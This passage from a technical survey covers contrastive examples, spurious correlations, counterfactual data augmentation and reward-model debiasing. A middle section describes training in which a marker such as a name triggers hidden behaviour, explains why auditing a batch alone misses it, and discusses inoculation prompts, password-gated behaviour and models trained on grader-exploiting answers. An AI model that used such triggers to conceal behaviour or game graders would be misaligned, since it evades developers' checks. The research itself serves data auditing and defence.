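A learner that assumes the wrong rule for choosing contrasts can do worse than one that uses only the labels. Suppose again that θ is 0.63, but an editor returns 0.7 as the contrast for 0.2. A learner that assumes 0.7 is the nearest contrast sets θ to 0.7 and rules out the correct value. A learner that uses only the labels still narrows θ to between 0.2 and 0.7. The theorems also assume that every label is correct and that the target is realizable, meaning that it is among the learner's hypotheses.

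*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner with less information. The learner sees pairs of inputs with different labels but doesn't know which input is positive or how the pairs were chosen. It can never distinguish a rule from its exact opposite, because both separate the same pairs.

*Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (Wang, Singla and Chen, 2021) replaces the fixed rule with a helpful teacher who knows how the learner chooses its queries. The learner discards a hypothesis only if that hypothesis mislabels an example, so it gains nothing from knowing why the teacher chose a particular contrast. An ideal teacher who can choose any contrast needs at most twice as many examples as the smallest set that singles out the correct hypothesis.

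Finding the ideal sequence is computationally hard, so Wang and colleagues study a greedy teacher, which always picks the permitted contrast that eliminates the most hypotheses. With N hypotheses, it sometimes needs on the order of √N times as many examples as the ideal teacher, and the learner can do better without the greedy teacher.

Wang and colleagues simulated the greedy teacher on 160 photographs of butterflies and moths and 200 artificial pictures of two kinds of insect. With a free choice of contrasts, the teacher always lowered the average number of examples, counting both queries and contrasts, that the learner needed to find the correct hypothesis. When the teacher could choose only from a few pictures, such as the opposite-label pictures closest to the query, the learner usually did worse than it did alone. Wang and colleagues explain that these contrasts mostly repeated what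 the query had already shown, while still adding to the number of examples.

### Counting queries and measuring reliance

None of these models includes a spurious feature, and the number of queries measures only how quickly the learner finds the correct rule. Once it has found that rule, it doesn't rely on snow. The learner can also query any input, including a husky in snow, which the original training set lacked. It could therefore identify the features that define a wolf from m labels alone, and contrasts would only reduce the number of queries.

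In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove results about removing spurious correlations. Instead of contrastive examples, their learner receives data from several environments, and only the spurious features can behave differently between them. They measure error as the distance between the combinations of features the learner selects and the correct ones.

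A learner may be unable to identify the relevant features, even with unlimited data, if the spurious ones behave the same way in every environment. It can succeed if their behaviour varies enough, and in one setting doubling the variation cuts the number of examples needed to about a quarter. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. A set of wolf and husky photographs and a set of their contrastive copies could serve as two such environments, since snow appears with wolves in the first and with huskies in the second.

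## When the contrast points to the wrong feature

When two training examples have different labels, a model links the labels to whatever differs between the examples, which may not be the feature a person had in mind. An editor who changes only a wolf's build teaches a classifier to ignore the tail, as happened in the small model. If all the huskies in a collection carry a photographer's stamp and the wolves don't, the stamp looks like a sign of a husky.

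### Edits that change only some relevant features

Joshi and He illustrate the first problem with a premise about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. An editor can turn this hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number occurs equally often with both labels, like the snow behind the wolf and the husky. The edited pairs then don't teach the model to use the number, although it might have learned to do so from ordinary pairs.

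In their linear model, editing all the relevant features removes the spurious weight. Joshi and He also work out what happens when editors change only some of them. Let t be the share of the relevant signal that the edits change, measured as the squared length of the edited features' averages. The result assumes that:

- every feature has a variance of 1
- the averages of the relevant features have a total squared length of 1, and so do those of the spurious features
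- in the test data, the relevant features behave as they did in training, but the spurious ones vary at random.

The error is the average squared difference between the model's score and the score of an ideal model, which uses all the relevant features and none of the spurious ones. Without any edits, it is 1/6. The proposition states that incomplete edits produce a larger error than no edits at all if

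t < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767

By this result, even editors who changed three quarters of the relevant signal would do more harm than good. But the published proof leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited relevant features, which are correlated because both follow the label. With that term included, the error after incomplete edits is

½ − t/(1 + t)

This is above 1/6 only when t is below ½. The qualitative conclusion still holds, but the threshold is lower than the paper states.

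The same model also gives the share of correct answers. The last column of the table is for a harsher test, in which the spurious features point to the wrong label:

| Share of relevant signal edited | Error | Accuracy, spurious features random | Accuracy, spurious features reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edited copies | 0.17 | 76% | 50% |
| A quarter | 0.30 | 69% | 69% |
| Half | 0.17 | 76% | 76% |
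| Three quarters | 0.07 | 81% | 81% |
| All | 0 | 84% | 84% |

Narrow edits therefore do harm when the spurious features stop being informative, but even narrow edits are better than none when those features become misleading.

### One kind of edit at a time

To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the edited inference pairs from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton by the kind of change. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single kind, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Each test set contained originals and edits of one kind. The figures are accuracies averaged over five runs:

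| Kind of edit in the test | Ordinary pairs | Trained on word replacements | Trained on insertions | Trained on phrase replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replaced | 75.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 77.1% |
| Words inserted | 74.9% | 68.6% | 79.3% | 76.4% |
| Phrase replaced | 76.8% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 75.3% |
| Number changed | 74.4% | 69.9% | 66.3% | 71.3% |
| Negation changed | 69.3% | 66.0% | 55.0% | 66.8% |
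| Words deleted | 65.8% | 61.8% | 69.8% | 70.2% |

The model trained on insertions did well on insertions but scored only 55.0% on negation edits, compared with 69.3% for ordinary training. The negation test had just 80 examples, so the gap is about 11 examples. Stronger evidence comes from the model trained on word replacements, which did worse than the ordinary one on all five other kinds of edit. Training on phrase replacements generalized better, probably because they are a broad category that includes many of the other changes.

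The damage depends on how much of the training set is edits. When Joshi and He used 7,000 pairs, only a tenth of them edits, the model trained on insertions scored 77.3% on negation edits, the same as the ordinary model. The many unedited pairs evidently kept the other relevant features useful.

They repeated the experiment on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with 683 edits among 9,427 training examples. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on every kind of edit, for example from 61.0% to 70.8% on changed numbers. Training on negation edits slightly lowered accuracy on replaced words and phrases. Models that have trained on edits have an advantage on these tests, as they do on the revised film reviews.

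### Biases that the edits strengthen

Editors who make the same change repeatedly can also create or strengthen a spurious feature. Huang and colleagues had suspected that this happened with negation in the edited inference pairs, and Joshi and He confirmed it by counting labels. Contradiction was already the most common label among the original pairs with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis, and the edited data made it more common.

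The models' errors followed the same pattern. On test pairs with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" added, models trained on edited data scored 49.6%, while those trained on the same number of ordinary pairs scored 57.5%. On natural MNLI pairs with a negation word but no contradiction, they scored 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively.

The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and entailment. When the premise contained more than 90% of the hypothesis's words, the share of entailments was higher in the edited data than in the originals. This time the tests could not show whether the models had become more biased. Both models scored below 10% on the HANS pairs that share many words but are not entailments, so their scores had little room to fall.

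These biases are hard to avoid because an editor can change a text's meaning only by changing its words, and the new words may introduce patterns of their own.

### More varied edits

If narrow edits cause the problem, a wider range of edits should reduce it. Joshi and He started with a training set that contained only insertion edits, then added one new kind of edit at a time while keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added more kinds.

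Collecting more edits from the same workers did not have the same effect. The edited inference data gave better results on MNLI than ordinary data up to about 2,000 examples, after which ordinary data did better. For question answering, adding more edited examples lowered scores on questions from another source. Joshi and He suspect that the models fitted the few kinds of edit in the data too closely.

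Edits also helped less when the model had better pretraining. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. A stronger model may be able to learn a relevant feature from its few occurrences in ordinary text.

Looser edits are one way to add variety. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, had a language model rewrite sentences from film reviews instead of changing a few words. Their program works as follows:

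1. It finds the words that name what the sentence is about, such as "film" or "plot devices", and leaves out those that express an opinion.
2. A version of GPT-2 trained only on text with the opposite sentiment writes a new sentence.
3. A search procedure steers the output towards sentences that contain the words from step 1.

In one original sentence, a reviewer "unfortunately" had to rent a console to play a game but "can't wait to buy it" for another console. An earlier program changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately", which left the sentence positive. The looser rewrite kept the rental but ended with "can't recommend it", which reversed the verdict.

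RoBERTa did better on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews when trained with these rewrites than when trained with minimal edits from two earlier programs. In most of these tests, it also did better than when trained with the human edits by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton. Training with the human edits still worked better when the test examples were also human edits. Howard and colleagues found that the rewrites should remain fairly similar to the originals. This fits the theory, since a completely free rewrite would change many of the spurious features that have to stay the same.

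Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, get variety from existing text. For each training example, their program searches a large unlabelled collection for a passage that suggests a different label, and a language model uses that passage to make the edit. This improved accuracy on unfamiliar data more than other augmentation methods did, for both sentiment and inference. Showing the retrieved passages to human editors also made their edits more varied. Alternatively, Huang and colleagues suggest that experts could guide the workers towards particular weaknesses in the training data.

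Edits written by newer language models aren't necessarily better. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) used language models to write contrastive examples in several languages. In natural language inference, training on these examples made models less robust in English but more robust in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. This resembles Joshi and He's finding that edits help most when a model has little else to learn from, but the 2026 study didn't test whether that explains the difference between languages.

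### Editors who guess the most likely context

Counterexamples can also be too narrow. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* analyses editors who look at an example, assume the most likely explanation of how it came about, and edit it accordingly. In its example, a classifier predicts whether a product review is helpful. Only the information in the review should matter, so whether the reviewer liked the product is a spurious feature. An editor rewrites each review as if the reviewer had felt differently and keeps the helpfulness label.

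Nine out of ten reviewers are straightforward, and the tenth is sarcastic:

| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | positive tone | negative tone |
| Sarcastic | neutral tone | positive tone |

When a review has a positive tone, the editor assumes that the writer is straightforward and likes the product. This guess is right 90% of the time if likes and dislikes are equally common. The editor then writes a version with a negative tone. But the writer could also be a sarcastic person who dislikes the product and would have used a neutral tone if they had liked it. The editor never writes that neutral version, so the classifier learns to treat positive and negative tones alike but can still treat a neutral tone differently.

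A small numerical case shows how completely this can fail. Suppose the input is

x = z + 2u

where z is a spurious feature with the values −1 and 1, and u is background variation with the values −1, 0 and 1. The values −1 and 1 of u each have a probability of 40%, and 0 has a probability of 20%. The input can therefore be −3, −1, 1 or 3.

An input of 1 has two possible origins, z = −1 with u = 1 and z = 1 with u = 0. The first is twice as likely, and an editor who assumes it and switches z to 1 gets an input of 3. An editor who assumes the second and switches z to −1 gets an input of −1. Always assuming the most likely origin links 1 with 3 and −1 with −3, so the classifier can still treat positive and negative inputs differently. Considering every possible origin would link all four inputs and prevent this.

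According to the theorem, edits based on the most likely context never impose a stronger invariance than edits based on all possible contexts, and can impose a weaker one. The remedy is to give editors several plausible contexts, either by sampling them in proportion to their probability or by listing all the likely ones. The paper doesn't test this on real annotators, so it is unclear how often their guesses about context weaken the invariance in practice.

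### When correct examples draw attention to a marker

A contrast can also arise without anyone editing the examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied training sets in which some examples show an unwanted behaviour and share an irrelevant marker. They found that adding correct examples without the marker can make the behaviour much stronger when the marker appears.

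The clearest case is a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues first trained it normally. They then continued training with 500 digits from 0 to 4 that had a white square in one corner and the wrong label "7", together with correctly labelled digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 that lacked this marker. Finally, they repeated this second stage with 9,000 more digits from 0 to 4, all correctly labelled and without the marker. The table shows how often the network answered "7" for new digits:

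| Test digits | Without the added correct digits | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the marker | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the marker | – | at most 0.3% |
| 0 to 4 without the marker | 83.5% | near zero |

Without correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 in the training data, the network mostly learned to label such digits "7", with or without the square. Adding those digits ruled this out, because they look the same apart from the square but have other labels. The network then associated the label "7" with the square and applied it to digits that had never carried the square in training.

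The extra data therefore removed one mistake and created another. The amount of data did not cause this, because adding 9,000 correct examples of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead reduced the error on marked digits to 6.2%. Every run also had the same number of training steps.

The effect also occurs in language models. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that training a model to give archaic bird names could make it answer unrelated questions as if it lived in the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 600 requests that began with the name Michael and were answered with archaic bird names. When they then put the same name before general questions, a second model classified 8.1% of the answers as 19th-century in style. The figure was 71.9% when the training data also included requests from other people, answered with current bird names. It stayed low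 for questions that came with other names.

The judge was lenient. When a person reviewed 220 positive verdicts from runs with another small model, only 55.5% of the answers had a coherent 19th-century persona, though many of the rest contained archaic fragments. The 71.9% figure therefore probably overstates how often the full persona appeared. But the fragments also appeared only with the name Michael, so the link to the marker doesn't depend on how strict the judge was.

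### How the contrast shifts the behaviour to the marker

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Every marked example has two features that could account for the behaviour, the task (such as naming a bird) and the marker (the name Michael). Let b_task and b_marker be the shares of the behaviour that the model attributes to each. With n marked examples and m clean ones, the model minimises

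n(1 − b_task − b_marker)² + q·m·b_task² + a·b_task² + c·b_marker²

The first term is the misfit on the marked examples, which have both features and show the whole behaviour. The second is the misfit on the clean examples, which have the task but neither the marker nor the behaviour. The number q measures how closely the clean task resembles the marked one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task.

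The last two terms are the penalty. The constant a is much smaller than c because the task is a much stronger signal than a single name, and a strong signal has a large effect even with a small weight. For the same reason, the wolf classifier relied more on snow when the snow filled most of the frame.

At the minimum,

(a + q·m)·b_task = c·b_marker

and therefore

b_marker = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q·m))

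Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 marked examples and q = 1, it gives:

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the marker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

A general question from Michael contains the marker but not the task, so only the last column affects the answer. Without clean examples, the model learns to associate the behaviour almost entirely with naming birds and seldom shows it elsewhere. When clean examples are added, naming birds no longer explains the behaviour, which leaves only the marker. Clean data makes no difference if q is zero, and general instructions had almost no effect in the bird experiment. Modern names for the same birds had a stronger effect than names of other birds.

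A similar pattern occurs in Pavlovian conditioning. When two cues always appear together, a strong association between one cue and the outcome limits what an animal learns about the other. If the first cue then appears without the outcome, its association weakens and the second cue's association can strengthen.

Measurements inside a language model also fit this account. In another experiment, the behaviour was answering in German and the marker was again the name Michael. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training shifted the model's internal state in the direction that an explicit instruction to answer in German produces. The instruction itself shifted it by 736 units. Training on marked examples alone shifted it only slightly for every name, by 100 units for Michael and an average of 51 for the others. With clean examples added, the shift rose to 600 for Michael, while the shift for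 other names was mostly in an unrelated direction.

The account is incomplete. It predicts that marked examples alone never teach the behaviour, but one of the two language models learned it from enough of them. It also doesn't explain why the result depends on the training algorithm. Clarke and colleagues therefore present it as a simplified hypothesis.

### What this means for checking training data

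These results show that training a model on a suspicious batch of data and checking it for unwanted behaviour can miss a problem that appears when the batch is mixed with other data. In the German experiment, the training examples were lists of numbers with no German words, so reading them would not have revealed the problem either. A model trained on the marked lists alone never answered in German, but after training on the same lists mixed with clean ones, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never in the control prompts.

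Whether a batch is harmless can therefore depend on the rest of the training set. It would be more reliable to train a model on the batch together with the data it will accompany, then test the model with and without any feature found only in the batch. Testing only ordinary prompts would have missed the behaviour in all of these experiments.

Such markers can arise by accident. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised models, so the subject area shows which model an output came from. If the medical specialist has a bad habit and the others don't, the new model may learn the habit only for medical questions, where a general evaluation could miss it.

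Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising templates and tags that identify a source before mixing data. They did not test this defence, but their controls support it. When they removed the names from every example in nine versions of the German experiment, the model stopped answering in German in all nine. Someone would still have to identify the marker, which is harder when it is a subject or a writing style than when it is a name. The language models had only about four and eight billion parameters, and Clarke and colleagues designed the marked data themselves, so the experiments don't show how often this happens by accident in large training runs.

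### Making the condition narrower

Some developers deliberately mark unwanted behaviour in training data. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction asking for the behaviour to each training example that shows it. The model is supposed to attribute the behaviour to the instruction, so that it behaves well once the instruction is gone. This works only if the model connects the behaviour with that request and not with prompts in general.

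Clarke and colleagues found that contrast strengthens the connection in this case too. They trained Qwen3-8B on answers that exploited flaws in a grading rule, with an instruction that only the grade mattered. The model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time with that instruction. The rate rose to 15.7% when most of the training examples were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at about the untrained model's level.

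Contrast can be useful if the behaviour would otherwise appear everywhere. In another of their experiments, training on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice with no marker made 19% to 25% of answers misaligned. When those examples had an inoculation prompt and clean data was added, the rate was 3% to 5% without the prompt and 49% to 54% with it.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, use contrast deliberately to make the condition narrower. They consider training data in which most examples combine something desirable with something undesirable, such as correct technical terms with harmful financial advice. Discarding all of those examples would leave very little to learn from. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, has three parts:

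- It sets aside a small group of examples that are confidently free of the undesirable behaviour, in the main experiments 5% of the data.
- It gives these clean examples many different prompts that don't ask for the behaviour, and repeats them until they make up 25% of training.
- It gives all the other examples the same inoculation prompt.

They compared this with ordinary inoculation on six combinations of behaviours, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In all six, the undesirable behaviour appeared less often under prompts that didn't request it, including kinds of prompt absent from training. On average, the models also kept more of the desirable behaviour. In the three cases that involved harmful advice, the models gave fewer harmful answers to unrelated questions.

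Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the improvement. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the same examples equally often but gave them the inoculation prompt like the rest, the results improved less. The undesirable behaviour also appeared more often on average when the clean examples all had the same ordinary prompt than when their prompts varied. For one of the six combinations, which involved an unwanted poetic style, using a single prompt was worse than inoculating every example. If all the clean examples share one prompt, the model may associate good behaviour with that prompt. With many prompts, the main consistent difference between the clean and inoculated examples is that the inoculation prompt requests the undesirable behaviour.

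The method is sensitive to bad examples being mislabelled with ordinary prompts. This mistake made the unwanted behaviour much more common under those prompts because it removed part of the contrast. Putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt had little effect on behaviour under ordinary prompts. Keeping only the examples one is sure about is therefore safer, even if few remain. Repetition reduced the unwanted behaviour even when just 1% of the data was clean.

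A narrower condition still leaves the behaviour available to anyone who asks for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced the behaviour by replacing some of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, which works like adding counterexamples for the marker. Replacing up to half of them reduced the behaviour roughly in proportion but did not eliminate it. They also trained models to require a password as well as the request, pairing wrong passwords with clean answers as the contrast. Even the most effective wrong or altered password produced much less of the behaviour than the correct one.

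In all six cases, the researchers knew which behaviour was undesirable and had clean and bad versions of the same answers. They introduced labelling mistakes at random, whereas a real classifier might repeatedly miss the same subtle cases. They also did not search systematically for other prompts that bring the behaviour back, so there may be more of them than the tests found.

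## Both kinds of example in training reward models

Spurious features also affect language model training. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers to questions. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, or have it write several and keep the one with the highest score. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the language model learns to write long answers even when the extra length doesn't improve them.

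### From preferences to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers to the same question have the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Training makes people's actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the sum of

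−log σ(r(W) − r(L))

over all pairs, where W is the preferred answer and L the rejected one. Only the difference between the scores matters. In a linear reward model, a feature with the same value in both answers cancels out, so a pair of equally long answers provides no evidence about the weight for length.

Most pairs differ in length and style, and people's choices are correlated with those differences. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that raters disproportionately favour longer outputs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

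As with other labels, collecting more preferences does not solve the problem. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, show this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the same formula to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. Their equations also hold for a linear reward model. Let q be how much better the preferred answer is than the rejected one, and ℓ how much longer. With unlimited pairs and small score differences, the weights satisfy

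E[q²] w_q + E[qℓ] w_ℓ = 2E[q]

E[qℓ] w_q + E[ℓ²] w_ℓ = 2E[ℓ]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The weight on length is zero only if E[q²]E[ℓ] = E[qℓ]E[q], which means that length adds nothing to the prediction once the model knows the quality.

Suppose E[q²] and E[ℓ²] are 1, E[q] is 0.4, E[ℓ] is 0.3 and E[qℓ] is 0.2. The weights are then 0.71 for quality and 0.46 for length, so an answer one unit worse in quality still scores higher if it is more than about 1.5 units longer.

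Balancing the lengths so that preferred answers are no longer on average than rejected ones doesn't guarantee a zero weight either, because E[qℓ] can still differ from zero. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested such balancing on several datasets, and on one of them, RLCD, the reward model's scores remained strongly correlated with length.

### Rewriting one quality at a time

Crome, a method from Google DeepMind, adds both contrastive pairs and ties to the preferences. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe the procedure:

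1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, reads a question with its preferred and rejected answers and names five qualities that matter, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. For each quality, it rewrites the preferred answer to be worse and the rejected answer to be better, and tries to leave everything else alone. A further prompt checks each rewrite.
3. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the better version counts as preferred.
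4. The program attaches other copies of the original and rewritten pairs to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
5. A reward model trained only on the original preferences scores the new pairs. The program keeps those on which its prediction is more than 20 percentage points from the label.

Nobody has to name a spurious feature at any stage. Srivastava and colleagues expanded UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 preference pairs, to about 3.5 times its original size.

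In one example, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The preferred answer explains that greenhouse gases "trap heat in the atmosphere", while the less accurate version claims they "make the sky brighter". The reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. If the program attaches both answers to a question about repairing a bicycle, neither is useful, so the model learns to score them equally.

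The same example contains several faulty edits. The check rejected a supposedly more concise version of the other answer that removed the table's header and shortened little else. It accepted a wordier version of the preferred answer, even though the added text contradicted the original on whether cleared land reflects more or less sunlight. That pair was supposed to differ only in conciseness, but it also differs in accuracy.

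Training minimises the sum of two losses:

−Σ log σ(r(W) − r(L)) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The first sum covers the original preferences and the contrastive pairs. The second covers the ties, and d is the difference between the two scores in a tie. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1. Their printed formula has an extra minus sign in the second part, which would reward large differences, but they say they want d close to zero.

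The loss for a single tie is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at d = 2. Its slope is ½ tanh(d/2), so a tie doesn't change the model if the two scores are already equal.

### Scores on RewardBench

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a plain reward model and with RRM, a method from 2024 that adds answers taken from other questions. They tested two designs. A Bradley–Terry model scores each answer separately, while a pairwise model reads both answers and predicts which is better. RewardBench, the main test, consists of answer pairs in four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The last two columns give the difference between Crome and RRM in percentage points:

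| Base model and design | Plain | RRM | Crome | Chat-Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% | +1.3 | +12.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% | −3.3 | +10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% | −3.1 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% | −1.0 | +6.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% | +6.3 | +7.5 |
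| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% | +4.3 | +9.9 |

Crome had the highest average in all six comparisons, mostly because of its Safety and Reasoning scores. It scored below RRM on Chat-Hard in three of them. On the ordinary Chat pairs, it scored 0.3 to 1.5 points below the plain model in all six. The results for the 9B models are averages of three training runs that varied little, while the smaller models had one run each.

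Part of the improvement could come from the knowledge of Gemini, which wrote the new pairs. When Gemma-3-27B-IT, a smaller open model, wrote them instead, the 9B pairwise model averaged 85.2%. This is still higher than RRM's average, although the model's Chat-Hard score was 3.3 points lower than RRM's.

A second benchmark, reWordBench, changes the wording or formatting of the RewardBench pairs, such as by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct it because its makers had not released the data. The 9B pairwise model scored 72.7% with Crome, 64.7% with RRM and 60.0% with plain training. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, where the old correlations still held, Crome scored 74.0%, slightly below the other two. This pattern would be expected of a model that relies less on spurious features. However, the Crome model lost 19.8% of its RewardBench accuracy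 when the pairs were reworded, and the RRM model lost 21.5%. Much of Crome's advantage on reWordBench therefore comes from higher accuracy in general.

The researchers also used the 9B pairwise models to choose among several answers to harmful prompts. With two answers to choose from, attacks succeeded 32.2% of the time with Crome and 32.8% with the plain model. With 32 answers, the figures rose to 39.4% and 42.1%. More choice led to more harmful answers with both reward models, but the increase was smaller with Crome.

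### What the ties add

Srivastava and colleagues also trained a version with contrastive pairs and no ties, and compared it with versions that had ties of different kinds:

- **Unrelated question:** two answers to one question, attached to another.
- **Paraphrase:** an answer and a rewording of it.
- **Aligned content:** the preferred answer and a copy of the rejected one, rewritten to match its content while keeping the rejected answer's style.

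Every version with ties did better than the one without. This comparison directly tests whether training for invariance improves on training for sensitivity alone. Ties using unrelated questions gave the highest average on RewardBench, and ties using aligned content gave the highest on reWordBench. No version had ties without contrastive pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how well ties would work alone.

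Srivastava and colleagues explain that rewriting an answer to change a relevant quality often changes spurious features too. For example, a clearer answer may need more words, so a contrastive pair for clarity also links length with the better answer. If the program attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question, they still differ in length, but which one is clearer no longer matters.

The table illustrates this by showing the model's weights for quality and length after adding one or two groups of pairs, each as large as the original set. In the contrastive pairs, one answer is better by one unit. In the ties, the answers are equally good but differ in length by one unit. The weights are approximate because the equations assume small score differences.

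| Added pairs | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Extra length that offsets one unit of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| Ties | 0.76 | 0.22 | 3.4 |
| Contrastive, equal length | 1.37 | 0.33 | 4.2 |
| Contrastive, better answer half a unit longer | 1.18 | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Contrastive, better answer half a unit longer, and ties | 1.29 | 0.31 | 4.2 |

Contrastive pairs of equal length work mainly by increasing the weight on quality. When the better answer is also longer, most of the benefit disappears, and the weight on length rises above its starting value. Adding ties shrinks this spurious weight but, like the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, does not bring it to zero.

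A theorem by Srivastava and colleagues describes the ideal case. Suppose there are k relevant and ℓ spurious attributes, each either present or absent, and the true reward depends only on a few relevant attributes and pairs of them. Each edit changes one relevant attribute and no spurious one. The learner sees the exact difference in true reward for m such edits, and chooses the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values that fit. Its error is then at most proportional to

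R · (1/k + √(log(k + ℓ)/m))

where R is the total size of the true weights outside the largest ones, whose number is proportional to k. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside a logarithm, so thousands of them would add little to the error. If the true reward has few enough non-zero weights, R is zero and the learner recovers it exactly.

The theorem assumes that changing a relevant attribute never changes a spurious one. Srivastava and colleagues reject this assumption when they explain why ties are needed. The theorem also leaves out the original preferences, which keep rewarding length during real training.

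A network trained on ties with unrelated questions could learn to ignore style when both answers are irrelevant but still use it when they are relevant. Srivastava and colleagues write that these ties teach a model to reward bullet points "only if the content of the answer is relevant". Aligned-content ties involve two relevant answers, which may be why they did better on reWordBench, but they depend on a language model matching the content correctly.

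### Penalising named biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues took the opposite approach and named the spurious features in advance: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. To test reward models, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one of these features, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Because GPT-4o wrote both, its writing habits should not have distinguished them.

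Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the answer with the added feature. Miscalibration is the share in which its choice differs from that of most human judges. On average, four reward models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the answer with added jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

To correct the models, the program selects training pairs in which neither answer has the feature. GPT-4o adds it to the rejected answer, and the other answer remains the preferred one. Bharadwaj and colleagues call these examples contrastive, but they are counterexamples, since the label stays the same. Further training used between 500 and 1,000 of them for each feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

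| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. Three of the researchers were the human judges for vagueness because the questions needed expert knowledge, so the strongest result depends on their own judgements.

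For length, the models chose the longer answer less often, but their agreement with people barely increased. This can happen because skew is only an overall rate, and people may prefer the longer answer on different questions than the model does. People also agreed with one another least often about length, which makes any improvement harder to detect.

The correction was unnecessary for list formatting and flattery, because the models had already chosen lists as often as people did and flattering answers less often. These pairs teach a model to penalise the added feature, since it always appears in the rejected answer, whereas ties teach the model to ignore it. Suppose a developer adds penalising pairs to the two-feature model's training data, as many as there are preferences, with the same differences in quality but with the rejected answer always one unit longer. The weight on length changes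 from 0.46 to −0.63, so the model now rewards short answers.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses a similar penalty but sets its strength so that the average difference in style is exactly zero when training starts. This removes a bias that randomly labelled ties leave in the original preferences, but the guarantee requires an assumption about the data, which using ties does not.

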